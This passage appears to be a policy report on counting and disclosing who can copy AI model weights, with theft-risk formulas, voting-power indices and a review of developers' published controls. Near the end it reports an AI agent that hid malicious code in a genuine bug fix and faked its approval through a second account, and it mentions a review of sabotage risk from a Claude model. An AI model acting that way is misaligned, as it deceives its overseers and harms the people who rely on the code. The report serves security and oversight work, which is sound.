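Adding approvers can also make each one less careful. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, two of the FBI's joint terrorism task forces, in San Diego and Washington, knew that he had been emailing a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each task force thought the other was monitoring the emails, and neither was. Three approvers who receive the same request may each assume that the other two have read it. The developer can reduce this risk by giving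 them different jobs, so that one checks the command, another phones the destination and the third compares the request with the schedule.

Requiring a third person also takes time. Three people have to be available for every request, and the developer needs enough trained staff to cover nights and holidays.

For physical access, RAND's level 4 rule is that no single person or pair may reach the weights without further approval. In the earlier example of a guarded machine room, sixteen people formed 75 pairs that could reach the weights. If one of three duty officers in another building must also approve each entry, the 75 pairs become 225 groups of three, and the sixteen joint holders become nineteen. Two colluding insiders can then no longer get in by themselves, provided that the officers check each request. If one officer approves every request without checking, the same 75 pairs can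 still reach the weights.

The rule covers physical access, so it doesn't stop two engineers who can approve each other's exports from their desks. To stop them, the developer would have to require a third approval for exports too. This would burden researchers who use the weights every day, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures at levels 4 and 5 that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. A developer can limit the burden by requiring three people only when a full copy of the weights would leave its control. If such copies are rare, the third approval will delay very little work.

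## Choose a counting rule and work out the number

Turning a checked list of sufficient groups into a number requires a rule for how much to count a person who can't act alone. Different rules give very different numbers for the same staff.

The test case is an invented developer with two storage administrators, each of whom can read a backup of the weights without anyone else's help. Any two of its twenty engineers can together export the weights from the main store. Any three of its five custodians can combine their shares of a recovery key to reach the weights. Nobody has more than one of these roles.

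| Rule | Administrators | Engineers | Custodians | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole holders only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone | 2 | 20 | 5 | 27 |
| Each person as 1/M | 2 | 10 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| By group size | 2 | 20 | 5 | 2, 20 and 5 |

The 1/M rule counts each person as 1/M, where M is the number of people their group needs for access, so an engineer counts as a half and a custodian as a third.

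### The case for each rule, and its main fault

The **sole holders only** rule counts the people who can reach the weights alone. A thief who controls one of them needs nobody else, so they are the most urgent problem. If the developer puts the backup behind a two-person rule, the count correctly falls from two to zero, because no administrator can then steal the weights alone. The rule's fault is that the size of the joint pool doesn't affect the count.

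The **everyone** rule counts all 27 people, because each could take part in a theft and a spy could usefully start with any of them. It requires no guesses about who would help whom, and a developer can lower the count only by taking access away from people. The drawback is that adding a two-person rule doesn't lower the count.

**Counting each person as 1/M**, where M is the number of people an action needs, produces a single number, lowers the count for every extra person required, and takes a minute to work out. It treats two people who can only act together as equal to one person who can act alone, but the fraction has no basis in how thefts happen. A half is too low if it is easy to get a colleague's help, and far too high if it is almost impossible. If two people are needed, the rule also makes a pool of a hundred engineers five times as bad as a pool of twenty, although the number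 of pairs that could steal the weights rises from 190 to 4,950.

**By group size.** Reporting "2, 20 and 5" requires no assumptions and keeps the most information, since a reader can work out the other three counts from it. But it doesn't always show which of two developers is better, because the rule doesn't set how much each number matters. A rival with no sole holders and sixty engineers, any two of whom can reach the weights together, would report "0, 60 and 0", which is better on the first number and worse on the second.

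A person with several roles should be counted once, under the smallest group in which they can reach the weights. If one custodian were also an engineer, the developer would have 26 people with access, and that custodian would count as an engineer.

### Why voting theory doesn't settle it

A similar question comes up with committees, where a member who can't pass a motion alone still has some power. Economists and political scientists have developed several indices to measure that power, and one of them might be used here.

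The Shapley–Shubik index is one of the best-known indices. It is based on every order in which the twenty engineers could agree to a theft, one after another. Each engineer's index is the share of those orders in which her agreement is the one that first makes the theft possible.

When any two of the twenty engineers suffice, the second to agree always gets the credit. Each is equally likely to be second, so each has an index of 1/20. If one engineer were enough, the first to agree would get the credit, and if all twenty had to agree, the last would. Each engineer's index would still be 1/20, so the index doesn't distinguish a developer where any of the twenty can act alone from one where all twenty must act together.

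This number follows from conditions that the index has to meet. According to *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (2018), Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the gains from cooperation satisfies four particular conditions. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) gives a similar result for yes-or-no votes. Only two of the conditions are needed here: interchangeable people must receive equal credit, and the credit must add up to 1. Any index that meets both gives each engineer 1/20.

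A fixed total suits questions about how members share power. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), for example, compares each country's index with its share of the population. But a reviewer of weight access wants to know how large the total is.

The index works better when people have different kinds of access. Across the invented developer's 27 people, it gives each administrator 8.8 percent of the credit, each engineer 4.1 percent and each custodian about 0.2 percent, which is a sensible order. But the shares always add up to 100 percent, so they don't show whether 27 or 2,700 people have access, and the sizes of the gaps depend on an assumption that doesn't suit theft.

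Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, explain the assumption using reliability engineering, which studies how the failure of parts affects a machine. A sufficient group corresponds to what engineers call a minimal path set, a set with just enough parts to keep the machine working. Each part works with some probability p. A part's importance is the machine's chance of working if that part works, minus its chance of working if that part has failed.

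For theft, "working" means the thief succeeds, and p is the chance that a given person takes part. The Shapley–Shubik index is a person's importance averaged over every value of p from 0 to 100 percent. The Banzhaf index is the person's importance when p is 50 percent. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* credits Straffin (1977) with a similar account, in which the Banzhaf index results if each voter's chance of agreeing is a separate random number, and the Shapley–Shubik index results if all voters share one random number.

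Both assumptions are defensible for a vote on an unknown motion. But a 50% chance that each engineer would join a theft is far too high, and assuming it changes how much an engineer seems to matter compared with a sole holder.

| Assumed chance that each person takes part | Importance of an engineer | Importance of a custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 0 to 100% (Shapley–Shubik) | 46% of a sole holder's | 2.7% |
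| 50% (Banzhaf) | 90% | 38% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.06% |

An individual engineer's Banzhaf index can rise when theft becomes harder. Suppose each of the twenty engineers is as likely to join as not. If any engineer can act alone, each has an index of 1 in 524,288, because she makes a difference only when none of the other nineteen takes part. The two-person rule makes theft harder but raises her index to 19 in 524,288, because she now makes a difference when exactly one other engineer takes part. If all twenty must agree, her index returns to 1 in 524,288.

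Some people rescale the Banzhaf index so that the members' shares add up to 1, which gives every engineer 1/20 again. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) notes that this rescaling loses some information.

One measure from the same field does give a total. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, defined a committee's power to act as the share of all possible sets of members that could pass a motion by voting in favour, counting each set once. He found that the original United Nations Security Council was nearly immobilised. A resolution needed seven of the eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so only 57 of the 2,048 possible sets, or under 3 percent, could pass one. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) describes Coleman's measure as the usual one for how easily a group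 can reach a decision.

Coleman's measure is useless for the engineers if applied directly. More than 99.99 percent of all possible sets of engineers contain at least two people, so requiring two people instead of one hardly changes the result. But the measure is also the chance that the committee acts when each member has an even chance of agreeing. Replacing that even chance with a small one gives the chance of a theft.

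### A count based on the risk of theft

Let p be the chance that a thief gains control of a given person within a period such as a year, by winning them over, forcing them or tricking them. Assume for now that p is the same for everybody and that what happens to one person doesn't affect anyone else. If p is 1 percent, the twenty engineers are in one of three situations at the end of the year.

| Engineers under a thief's control | Chance | Chance that a theft follows |
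|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0 |
| Exactly one | 16.5% | c |
| Two or more | 1.7% | 1 |

Here c is the chance that a thief with one engineer also gets the help of a second, because the compromised engineer wins over, forces or misleads a partner. The risk that the pool as a whole leads to a theft, T, is therefore

T = P(two or more) + c × P(exactly one).

With c at 0.1, T is 1.69 percent plus a tenth of 16.52 percent, which comes to 3.34 percent.

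A reviewer may find a number of people easier to use than a percentage. If N sole holders each have a chance p of falling under a thief's control, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The sole-holder equivalent of a pool is the N for which this equals T. Solving for N gives

N = ln(1 − T) ÷ ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm, a standard calculator function. For T at 3.34 percent and p at 1 percent, N is about 3.4. As a check, three sole holders would carry a risk of 2.97 percent and four would carry 3.94 percent, so the answer should lie between them.

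The following table gives the sole-holder equivalents of three pools in which any two people suffice, with p at 1 percent.

| Chance of getting a partner (c) | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 35.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 59.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

If a compromised engineer can never get a partner, the thief must compromise two people separately. That is rare among five people but fairly likely among a hundred, so the equivalent number of people with solo access grows much faster than the pool. It is about eighteen times as large for a hundred engineers as for twenty. If a compromised engineer can always get a partner, the two-person rule gives no protection and everyone counts in full.

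The table also suggests that the best way to reduce risk depends on the size of the pool. In the pool of five, nearly all the risk comes from one compromised person getting help, so better approvers reduce it most. In the pool of a hundred, lowering c from 0.1 to 0 removes only about five of 35.7 sole-holder equivalents, so a developer with that many people needs a smaller pool.

### The total for the invented developer

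Sole-holder equivalents can be added across pools if the pools are independent, which is why the formula uses logarithms instead of dividing T by p. The administrators count as 2. The custodians need a slightly longer formula because access takes any three of them. A thief who controls three or more succeeds. If he controls two, he needs one more partner and has chance c of getting one. If he controls one, he needs two more, and his chance is c × c if getting each partner is independent of getting the other.

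| | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 administrators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 engineers | 1.7 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 20 |
| 5 custodians | 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Sole-holder equivalents | 3.7 | 5.4 | 13.7 | 27 |

The simple rules are special cases. Counting everyone gives the same answer as assuming that a compromised person always gets the partners she needs. Counting only sole holders is right if a compromised person never gets those partners and p is so small that a thief has no realistic chance of compromising two people separately.

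The 1/M rule gives nearly the same results as setting c to a half. For two people who can only act together, the results match exactly at every value of p. The chance that a thief controls both is p × p, and half the chance that he controls exactly one is p × (1 − p). These add up to p, the risk from one sole holder. For the twenty engineers, the rule gives 10 and the risk calculation gives 10.4. The developer's two totals both round to 13.7, partly by luck, because the rule undercounts the engineers and overcounts the custodians by almost the same amount.

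A reviewer who counts joint holders as halves is assuming that a compromised engineer has an even chance of getting a colleague's help. A reviewer who finds that too pessimistic should use a smaller fraction. When p is small, a pool where any two people suffice counts as roughly c times its size, so with c at 0.1, twenty engineers count as about two.

### How much the answer depends on p and c

Nobody has measured p or c for people with access to model weights, so the values here are assumptions chosen to show how the count behaves. The 60 to 80 percent chance that RAND's experts gave for winning over an employee can't serve as p, because it is an attacker's chance of success against a whole company, while p is the chance for one particular person in one period.

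A developer's own record doesn't help much either. Suppose twenty engineers have worked for ten years without a known incident. If p were 1.5 percent a year, a record that clean would still occur about 5 percent of the time, so it can't comfortably rule out that rate. The record also leaves out anyone a thief controls without the developer knowing.

The sensible response is to calculate the count for a range of values. These are the results for the twenty engineers.

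| | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| c = 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| c = 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 11.8 |

If c is 0, the answer depends heavily on p. When a compromised engineer has a reasonable chance of getting help, p matters much less, because it affects the pool and the sole holders used for comparison in nearly the same way. With c at 0.5, raising p fifty-fold moves the answer only from 10.0 to 11.8, so most of the work should go into estimating c.

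The number also depends on how many years it covers. An engineer recruited by a spy this year can act with one recruited three years from now, if nobody catches the first before then. A yearly chance of 1 percent adds up to about 4.9 percent over five years, and with c at 0 the twenty engineers then count as 5.9 sole holders instead of 1.7. A one-year count assumes that compromised staff are discovered or leave before a second one appears.

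### Estimating c

The value of c combines all the ways a second person can fail as a check. Disguised test requests give some evidence about deception, but no equally good test exists for coercion or collusion.

For collusion, c depends on whether people who refuse to help also report the request. Suppose a compromised engineer can ask any of her nineteen colleagues, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing. If everyone who refuses reports her, she gets one attempt, and c is 0.05. If nobody reports her, she can ask all nineteen, and the chance that at least one agrees is 62 percent.

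With p at 1 percent, the twenty engineers count as 2.5 sole holders in the first case and 12.7 in the second, although they are equally honest in both. A developer can therefore greatly reduce its risk by having staff who report suspicious approaches without fear of punishment, and this may cost less than screening people more thoroughly. The example also shows a problem with using the same c to compare pools of different sizes. Where refusals go unreported, a larger pool has more people to ask, so c should rise with the size of the pool.

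### What the formula leaves out

Assuming that everyone has the same p is unrealistic but changes the result little. If half the engineers had a chance of 0.5 percent and the other half 1.5 percent, the risk of two or more falling under a thief's control would be 1.67 percent instead of 1.69 percent.

Independence is a much more serious assumption. A state might ignore the developer for years and then target all of its engineers at once. Suppose p is 10 percent in one year out of ten and 0 in the others. The average is still 1 percent a year, but with c at 0, the twenty engineers count as 8.9 sole holders instead of 1.7. Anything that exposes many people at the same time, such as a flaw in the laptops they all use, has a similar effect.

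The formula can also overstate the risk, because it assumes that any two compromised engineers will act together. One may be working for a foreign intelligence service and the other for a competitor, with neither aware of the other. The formula is right when one intelligence service has recruited both and can coordinate them.

The count also depends on the approval rules. If twelve of the engineers could only request a copy and eight could only approve one, the pool would count as 0.9 sole holders instead of 1.7, with p at 1 percent and c at 0. The number of sufficient groups falls by about the same proportion, from 190 to 96, because when p is small and c is 0, the risk is roughly the number of pairs multiplied by p squared.

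Requiring any three people to cooperate instead of any two makes a large difference only if a thief has to win over each partner separately. For the twenty engineers with c = 0.5, the third person then lowers the count from 10.4 sole holders to 5.1. If one altered approval page would mislead two partners as easily as one, the count falls only to 9.6.

A single figure such as 5.4 looks more precise than it is, because it relies on so many assumptions. "Between four and fourteen, depending mainly on how often a compromised engineer could get a colleague's help" reflects that uncertainty and is still far more informative than 2 or 27.

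### Which count for which purpose

**A list of people to screen and protect** should include everyone, even those who count as a fraction under another rule. A spy may approach a custodian without knowing that she needs two colleagues to reach the weights, and a kidnapper who misunderstands the approval rules is just as dangerous to her family. All 27 people should know whom to call if they are approached or threatened.

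The developer can still use the risk calculation to set priorities within that list. With p at 1 percent and c at 0.1, a thief who already controls an administrator can certainly reach the weights. A thief who controls an engineer has about a 26 percent chance of reaching them through the engineers, and one who controls a custodian has a 1.4 percent chance through the custodians. The developer should start by taking away the administrators' ability to act alone, and should give them the closest attention until it does.

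**Comparing developers** calls for the count by group size, which doesn't depend on guesses, so a developer can't improve its result by choosing convenient values of p and c. If one developer has no more people than another at any group size, and both have the same approval rules, it is reasonable to rank the first ahead on this measure.

When the numbers conflict, the ranking can depend on the assumptions. With c at 0 and p at 0.1 percent, the rival with sixty engineers and no sole holders counts as 1.7 sole holders and the invented developer as 2.2, so the rival looks slightly better. If p is 1 percent, the rival counts as 12.9 and the invented developer as 3.7, which reverses the order. An outsider ranking the two has to apply the same assumptions to both and should say whether changing those assumptions changes the order.

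**Judging the risk of theft** calls for sole-holder equivalents, calculated over a range of assumptions. They are most useful for choosing between improvements. Suppose the invented developer can make only one of three changes: removing one administrator's access, halving the number of engineers, or requiring three engineers for each export instead of two.

| Change | Sole holders only | Everyone | Each as 1/M | Sole-holder equivalents (p = 1%, c = 0.1) |
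|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| Remove one administrator | 1 | 26 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| Cut to ten engineers | 2 | 17 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Require three engineers | 2 | 27 | 10.3 | 2.5 |

A manager whose target is the number of sole holders would remove the administrator, while one whose target is the headcount or the 1/M count would cut the engineers. Requiring three engineers is the best change by the risk calculation, but if c is a half, the last two changes are almost level at 8.4. The count a developer's board adopts as a target will influence what the security team does, and it would be a mistake to adopt one only because it is easy to calculate.

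**Checking a limit** depends on what its author meant to count. RAND caps the number of people who can copy the weights at twenty and also requires several people to approve each full copy. Converting joint holders into sole-holder equivalents to meet this cap would therefore give a developer credit twice for the same approvals. With p at 1 percent and c at 0.1, it would let the developer give access to 67 engineers, as long as no one could act alone. Counted by heads, the invented developer's 27 people put it seven over the cap, even if they carry only as much risk as five or six sole holders.

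## Publish the count so that an outsider can check it

Outsiders can use a count only if the developer explains what it covers and lets someone independent test it. So far, AI developers have published more about their approval procedures than about how many people can use them.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its two-person rule several times since 2024. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan to end lasting, high-privilege access to the weights, which is reproduced in the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would instead get temporary access after using a hardware security key, giving a justification and getting an employee's approval.

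Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule of this kind that was in force by May 2025. Any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The rule is one of more than 100 new controls that the company introduced for ASL-3, the stronger protections it first applied to Claude Opus 4.

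This description includes some of the details a count depends on. The second person acts before access begins instead of only reviewing the log later, and access ends without anyone having to withdraw it. But a reader can't tell how long the permission lasts, whether it lets the employee copy the weights or only work with them, or how many employees can request or approve access. Anthropic's figure of 5.2 percent of employees in security and related roles measures security effort, not how many people can reach the weights.

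The term "second party" also leaves it unclear who approves. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that a second employee must approve each request, which seems to rule out approval by a supplier or an AI model. The distinction matters because Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes.

In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. It was referring to its controls in general and didn't say whether any exceptions applied to weight access. An exception to the two-person rule can create a sole holder, so an outsider can't tell from this how many sole holders Anthropic had, if any.

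Later reports withhold some of the detail. In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable security controls and attached a footnote to the approval rule, but removed the footnote's text for public safety reasons. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, Anthropic again listed ten controls and removed caveats on six without identifying which six. Readers could tell in February that information about the approval rule was missing, but they couldn't tell from the August list whether the rule was one of the six.

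### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic also publishes a list of the attackers that its ASL-3 protections should stop. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the list includes internal employees, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders. A sophisticated insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access to them. A basic insider has neither kind of access.

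Before that version took effect in May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history. After the change, Anthropic no longer promised that ASL-3 would stop anyone who can request access to the weights. The two-person rule still makes theft harder for these people, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole are strong enough to stop them. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

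The definition is useful for counting because it includes people who can request access, whether or not they have it today. But it seems to exclude an approver who can't request access herself, although she is a joint holder. Read literally, both definitions cover an engineer who may request access but currently has none, though Anthropic presumably meant to treat her as sophisticated.

The phrase "systems that process model weights" has been more disputed. Anthropic sells access to its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose machines must process the weights to answer customers. After version 2.2 came out, readers argued publicly about whether those companies' staff count as insiders. One critic thought almost everyone would take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee. On that reading, a cloud company's executives and data-centre staff are outsiders whom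 ASL-3 is supposed to stop, and the critic doubted it could.

An Anthropic employee replied that the term could include people at partner companies. But the employee had understood it to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. More people inside Anthropic than outside it would fit the definition. The critic estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the readers they had asked expected 50 to 100. Another participant objected that well-built cloud systems prevent the provider's own staff from reading customers' data, even if they can walk up to the machines. The critic answered that a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could probably still get the weights.

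None of these estimates is a published count, and outsiders can't tell which is closest. The exchange does show that a headcount would mean little unless Anthropic also explained whose staff it had counted. Under the definition of reach used here, a technician at a cloud company counts if he could get a full copy of the weights out, alone or with others, no matter who employs him or what his contract authorises. Whether he could is a technical question, and the evidence to answer it should exist, because Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval controls for model deployments.

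The wording also varies within the Risk Report of February 2026. In one passage, Anthropic excludes from scope sophisticated insiders "or insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". A footnote in a later appendix adds people who can request time-limited access to the excluded group. If every permission expires, a count of people with persistent access could be zero, while a count that includes people who can request access could run to hundreds.

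Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to report noteworthy changes. It also recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, all developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access wouldn't be significantly better able to cause a catastrophe. That would probably mean restricting or monitoring everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet this recommendation alone. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August that no leading AI developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

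### Reports about OpenAI

Press reports about OpenAI describe its access rules in general terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* cites a Financial Times report that staff could access only the projects they were specifically cleared for, and that internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The company had also introduced biometric access controls.

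Former employees give a less reassuring account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protecting against insiders and that its recent actions showed that this programme was working.

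These accounts concern technical information and meetings, and an employee who can read a model's code can't necessarily copy its weights. Even if outsiders know that a company clears people by project, they can't tell how many can reach the weights, because a project might have ten members or five hundred, and the administrators who run its storage may not be members.

### A statement for the invented developer

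A useful statement can be short. The invented developer with two administrators, twenty engineers and five custodians could publish the one below. Its details about expiry, researchers and the past year are also invented.

> On 30 September 2026, 27 people could obtain a full copy of our most capable model's weights outside our control. Two of them could do so alone. Twenty needed one other person from the same twenty, which makes 190 possible pairs. Five needed two others from the same five, which makes ten possible trios. We count each person once, under the smallest group in which they could act. An approval for a pair covers one copy to one destination and expires after four hours. A trio can rebuild a recovery key, which works until we replace it. We replace it within a day of each use. The count covers employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, including anyone who can change the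 approval rules or log in as a colleague. We believe that none of our cloud provider's staff can copy the weights, but we rely on the provider's own audit for this. The count leaves out customers, who can only send queries, and 85 researchers who can run code against the weights only on servers that limit how much data leaves. Over the previous twelve months, 34 different people were in this count at some time. We will end all single-person access by 31 December.

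The first paragraph gives readers the raw numbers, so they can apply whichever counting rule they prefer. They can also infer from the number of pairs whether the developer separates requesters from approvers, since 190 pairs means that all twenty engineers can approve each other.

The sentence about the cloud provider is there because the developer hasn't tested the provider's staff itself, and a reader might otherwise assume that it had tested them along with its own. The figure for the year also includes the seven people who have since left the count.

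The developer could add a sole-holder equivalent, such as "between four and fourteen", as long as it also gave the assumptions behind it. It should still publish the raw numbers, because a reader can use them to calculate an equivalent but can't reverse the calculation.

Publishing the count in the same form every six months shows whether security is improving. Suppose that by the next statement each administrator needs one engineer's approval to read the backup. The headcount is still 27 and the number of pairs has risen from 190 to 230, so neither figure shows an improvement. The more important change is that the number of people who can act alone has fallen from two to zero.

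### True statements that mislead

A developer can truthfully say "No individual has access to our model weights" when any two of 200 engineers, or 19,900 possible pairs, can export them together. If each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance a year of falling under a thief's control, and a compromised engineer has a 10 percent chance of getting a partner, the pool carries the same risk as about 34 people who can each act alone. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the equivalent is about 97 people. These figures come from the formula in "Choose a counting rule and work out the number" and have the same weaknesses, but no plausible assumptions would bring the risk to zero.

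When access expires, a developer can make an even more flattering statement. Suppose each of the 200 engineers opens one four-hour session a month. That is 800 hours of access in a month of about 730 hours, so on average 1.1 people have access at any moment. The developer could truthfully report that "typically only one person has access at a time". But a thief can wait for the right engineer's session, so the relevant count is still 200.

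| True statement | What could also be true | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Access to weights requires two people" | The rule covers the main store but not the backups | Which copies does the rule not cover? |
| "Nobody has persistent access" | Hundreds of people can get access by asking | How many people may ask, and how many may approve? |
| "Fewer than thirty employees can copy the weights" | Forty contractors can copy them too | Whose staff does the count include? |
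| "A second person approved all 1,200 requests" | Approvers spent six seconds on each, and emergency access never generated a request | How many requests did approvers refuse, and how often did staff use the emergency route? |
| "We have halved the number of people with access" | The developer moved half of them to a role that can still get a copy | What can those people do now? |

A developer that makes one of these statements isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. Its press office may have shortened a careful internal description, and the engineer who checked the shorter version may have found nothing false in it. Developers can avoid misleading readers by publishing the number of people for each group size next to any such statement, so that readers see both "no individual has access" and "200 people can get access with one colleague's help."

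### What a reviewer should ask for

To check the statement, a reviewer needs evidence from the system and from the people who use it, and no single item below is enough.

| Ask for | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The approval policy as the system enforces it, with every past change | Which actions needed a second person, and since when | That the policy covers every copy |
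| The lists of requesters and approvers, with dates | Who could take part in an approved copy on a given day | That each account belongs to a different person |
| Samples of approved and refused requests | Whether approvers saw enough to judge, and whether they ever refuse | That an unsampled request was honest |
| The time each approval took | That some approvals were too fast for anyone to have read the request | That the slow ones were careful |
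| A record of large data transfers, from a separate system | Whether data left without a matching approval | Where an approved copy went afterwards |
| A live attempt by one person to proceed alone | That the route stopped that account on that day | That no other route exists |
| Results of disguised bad requests | How often approvers catch that kind of request | How they would respond to a bribe or a threat |

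The change history should come first because the reviewer needs it to interpret everything else. If the developer switched on the two-person rule in June, an approval log from May can't show whether the rule works. If somebody removed the rule for two hours one night in August, the reviewer needs to know who did it and what left the store during those hours.

A random sample of requests can reveal a common mistake but will probably miss a rare event. If approvers made a certain mistake in 5 percent of 1,200 requests, a random sample of 59 has a better than 95 percent chance of including at least one case. But if only one of the 1,200 requests was a theft, the same sample has about a 5 percent chance of including it. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a "sampling-based audit" of whether its controls work in practice, along with independent testing by expert attackers. Sampling suits routine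 requests, but if sixty of the 1,200 could have put a full copy outside the developer's control, a reviewer should read all sixty.

The sample should include requests that somebody refused or withdrew. If someone is refused and sends the same request to a different approver an hour later, it's worth talking to both approvers. If the developer doesn't record refusals, the reviewer can't tell whether the approvers ever exercise judgement, and the developer should start recording them before the next review.

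An approval in the log proves only that an account approved something. In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute acted against real targets on the internet. rud.is reports that one agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval of the change. A dishonest employee with two accounts could fake an approval in the same way. The reviewer should therefore pick some approvals and ask the approvers in person, without warning, what they remember. An approver who remembers nothing about a request to copy the whole model either didn't read it or didn't approve it.

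The reviewer can also compare the approvals with a record of large transfers, if a different team keeps that record. A transfer of several hundred gigabytes with no matching approval means that the weights, or something as big, left by a route the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic limits how fast data can flow out of the systems that hold its weights, and found that it had to understand how data was leaving to build these limits. A developer with similar limits already has much of the record a reviewer needs.

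The reviewer should choose who makes the live attempt and when. At the invented developer, an engineer and a custodian would each try to copy a dummy file alone, and both should fail. A storage administrator, also working alone, should be able to copy it from the backup. If the administrator fails too, somebody has changed the system since the developer drew up its list, and other entries may also be out of date. Dummy files may already exist, since Anthropic's 2024 plan included planting fake model weights to detect intruders.

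The reviewer should write at least some of the disguised bad requests, because the security team knows what its own approvers usually look for. Thirty test requests are much more informative than ten, for the reasons given in "Test whether the second person is a real check".

If the invented developer's records are in good order, two people could probably do most of this in a couple of weeks, though that is a guess. The hardest part will probably be testing the cloud provider's staff, because the provider may refuse to let another company's reviewer do it.

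### Who should do the checking

A reviewer has to see details that the developer can't publish, and the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement about them. Anthropic tried one version of this arrangement with its *Sabotage Risk Report*, about the danger that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. It published the report with some passages removed, gave the missing text to an internal team and some outsiders, and asked them to comment on whether it was right to remove it. One of the outsiders, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received an unredacted copy. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

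That review covered an AI model's behaviour. A similar review of weight access would need someone who can test a storage system as well as read a document.

Anthropic's current policy usefully requires reviewers to have relevant expertise, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers comment on whether each redaction was justified, and they may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic guarantees a full review only when a report covers models that pass its threshold for automated AI research and also leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. It is working towards the same practice for other reports. It also commissions a roughly annual third-party review, but that review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, so it could confirm that Anthropic published its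 reports on time without testing any approvers.

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

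The arrangement is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. A reviewer of weight access can reduce this problem by publicly listing what the developer didn't let them check. A statement such as "We tested the main store and the recovery key, but the cloud provider refused us access" is more useful than a general endorsement.

An embedded evaluator who can request access to the weights on the same terms as an engineer is also a joint holder, and the next statement should count her. She rarely needs that access, because she can test the approval system with a dummy file.

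### What to keep out of the public version

The main argument against publishing a count is that it helps thieves, but a number helps them much less than job titles do. Suppose the invented developer employs 3,000 people. A spy who knows only that two of them can each take the weights alone has a one in 1,500 chance of picking one of the two at random. If the developer also reveals that the two are storage administrators, and six employees, including those two, describe themselves that way on a professional networking site, the chance rises to one in three.

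| Reader | What the developer gives them |
|---|---|
| The public | Numbers by group size, what an approval allows, exclusions, date and counting rule |
| The outside reviewer | All of that, plus the routes, job titles, logs and test results, and names on a screen at the developer's office |
| The few staff who maintain the count | The full list of names, under the same protection as other sensitive records |

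IANA publishes the names of the people who hold smart cards for the internet's root key. An AI developer that published a similar list would put its engineers and their families at risk, and it couldn't replace stolen weights the way IANA can replace a stolen key.

Publishing the group sizes could help a gang planning a kidnapping, since it would learn how many people it has to seize. It could also deter the gang if the numbers show that nobody can reach the weights alone. A developer whose weights can be reached by one person wouldn't get this benefit, because its statement would confirm that seizing one person is enough.

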